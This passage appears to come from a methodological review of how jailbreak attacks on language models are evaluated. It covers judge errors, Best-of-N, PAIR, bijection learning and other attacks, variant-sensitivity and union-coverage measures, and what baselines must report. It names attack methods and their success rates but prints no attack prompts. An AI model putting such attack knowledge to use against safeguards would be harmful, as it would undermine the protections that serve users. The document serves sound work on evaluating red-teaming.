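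These figures measure how accurate judges are on difficult cases, not on ordinary test results. People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the obvious refusals that judges usually get right. Difficult cases matter most when an attack makes thousands of attempts, because a single false positive can then make a request count as broken. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, and the errors are independent, 50 failed attempts will produce at least one false success about 39.5% of the time.

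A judge's false positives are especially likely to inflate the attack success rate (ASR) of Best-of-N attacks, because these attacks make so many attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks before correction and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that people agreed were harmful.

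That correction can go too far. Suppose only 30% of flagged answers are harmful, but a request has five flagged answers. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is a real success is 83%, not 30%. The correction also ignores successes that the judge missed. The corrected result is good evidence that Best-of-N's lead was unreliable, but weaker evidence that Best-of-N is the worst of these attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request, and testers could also have a person read them.

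Adding more judges has limited benefit because, for some requests, the judges nearly always agreed with one another and still disagreed with the human labels. The same paper also proposes testing only requests that judges handle well. Keeping the 41 easiest to judge raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, but it also changed what was measured. A defence could do well on those requests and badly on the ones that are harder to judge.

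### An attack at its best against one at its default

Most automated attacks have settings, such as the number of rounds or the prompt template. Researchers who propose a new attack often try many settings and report the best result, but run older attacks at a single published setting. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) argues that a single success rate doesn't adequately describe either attack, and proposes two measures to report alongside it.

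The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the gap between the best variant of an attack and the average variant, as a share of the best:

$$\text{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

Union coverage is the share of requests that at least one variant breaks. Suppose testers try three variants of an attack on the same ten requests. The first variant breaks requests 1 to 6, the second breaks 5 to 8, and the third breaks 1 and 9. Their ASRs are 60%, 40% and 20%, so the best is 60% and the mean is 40%. The gap between the best and the mean is one-third of the best ASR. Union coverage is 90%, because only request 10 survives all three variants.

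Maple and colleagues tested nine variants of PAIR and 36 variants of bijection learning, which teaches the model a code and sends the request in it. They used the same 100 requests and the same judge for both. On the model Mistral-7B, they found:

| Attack | Best variant | Mean of variants | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Bijection learning | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |

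Bijection learning's success rate is 12 points higher than PAIR's when both attacks run at their best settings, but PAIR's is 24 points higher when each attack's variants are averaged. The three PAIR templates averaged 20% with only one round. A paper that compared the best variant of bijection learning with one-round PAIR could therefore have reported that bijection learning was four times as successful.

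In the best variant of bijection learning, the code leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the request arrives in plain text. The code therefore can't explain the 81% success rate, which is hard to interpret without a "no attack" row.

Both measures depend on which variants the testers include. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 variants of bijection learning never succeeded. With only the six variants that leave every letter unchanged, the mean rises to 65.7% and VSM falls from 0.80 to 0.19. Researchers could make an attack look more consistent by leaving out the variants that fail. VSM is useful only when reported with the full list of variants and the reasons for choosing them.

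Union coverage can only rise as testers add variants, and each variant is another attempt, so it is unfair to compare the 100% that 36 variants achieved together with the 81% that the best variant achieved alone. A fairer comparison would run the best variant 36 times. If the 36 different variants still broke more requests, that would suggest their variety helped, not just the extra attempts.

Testers can also overstate an attack's ASR by choosing its best variant and reporting that variant's ASR on the same requests. Suppose 36 variants each have a true ASR of 50%, and their results vary independently. On 100 requests, the best scorer would reach about 60% by chance. Testing the chosen variant on new requests removes this bias.

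In response to the objection that researchers should report the best variant because a real attacker would use it, Maple and colleagues agree that its ASR is meaningful. A developer worried about a persistent attacker has even more reason to look at union coverage, since such an attacker can try many variants. But to decide which of two attacks is stronger, researchers have to give both the same opportunity for tuning, whether they report the best variant, the average or the union.

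### What a usable baseline has to state

A weak defender's score can serve as a reference only if it was measured with the same judge, requests and budget as the score it is compared with. Nguyen and colleagues report that PAIR's ASR on undefended Vicuna was 96% under keyword matching and 34% under the language-model grader. If a researcher used the grader to score a defence that does nothing, then compared the result with the published keyword figure, the defence would appear to cut the ASR by 62 percentage points.

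The budget has a similar effect. DeepInception scored 66% on Vicuna with five answers per request and 32% with one. A useless defence that faced only one answer would appear to halve the success rate. In both cases, the researcher could have found the mistake by rerunning the undefended model under the new conditions. When that is too expensive, the published baseline has to come with enough detail for others to match it:

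| What to state | Failure it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Number of answers per request, and whether the ASR counts answers or requests | Generation Exploitation had 392 answers per request and GCG had one |
| Results without an attack, at the same budget | Asking plain questions 50 times succeeded on 83% of them, close to the best attack's 88% |
| The exact requests and how the testers chose them | Only one of ten political questions clearly asked for something forbidden |
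| The model's version and its settings, including temperature | The share of requests broken within 49 answers rose with temperature, while the single-answer rate hardly changed |
| The judge's version, its definition of success and how it chose among answers | Translation scored 96.0% under one procedure and 2.7% under another |
| The judge's error rates for each defender and each attack | Two equally robust systems scored 46% and 60% |
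| All variants tried for every attack, and the requests used to choose among them | Bijection learning beat PAIR at its best setting and lost to it on average |

Researchers should also save each answer with its place in the sequence of attempts. A later team can then score the old baseline with a new judge or calculate its ASR for a smaller budget. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing records lacked enough detail. Some saved answers will be dangerous to publish, but researchers can give other testers controlled access to them and publish the verdicts.
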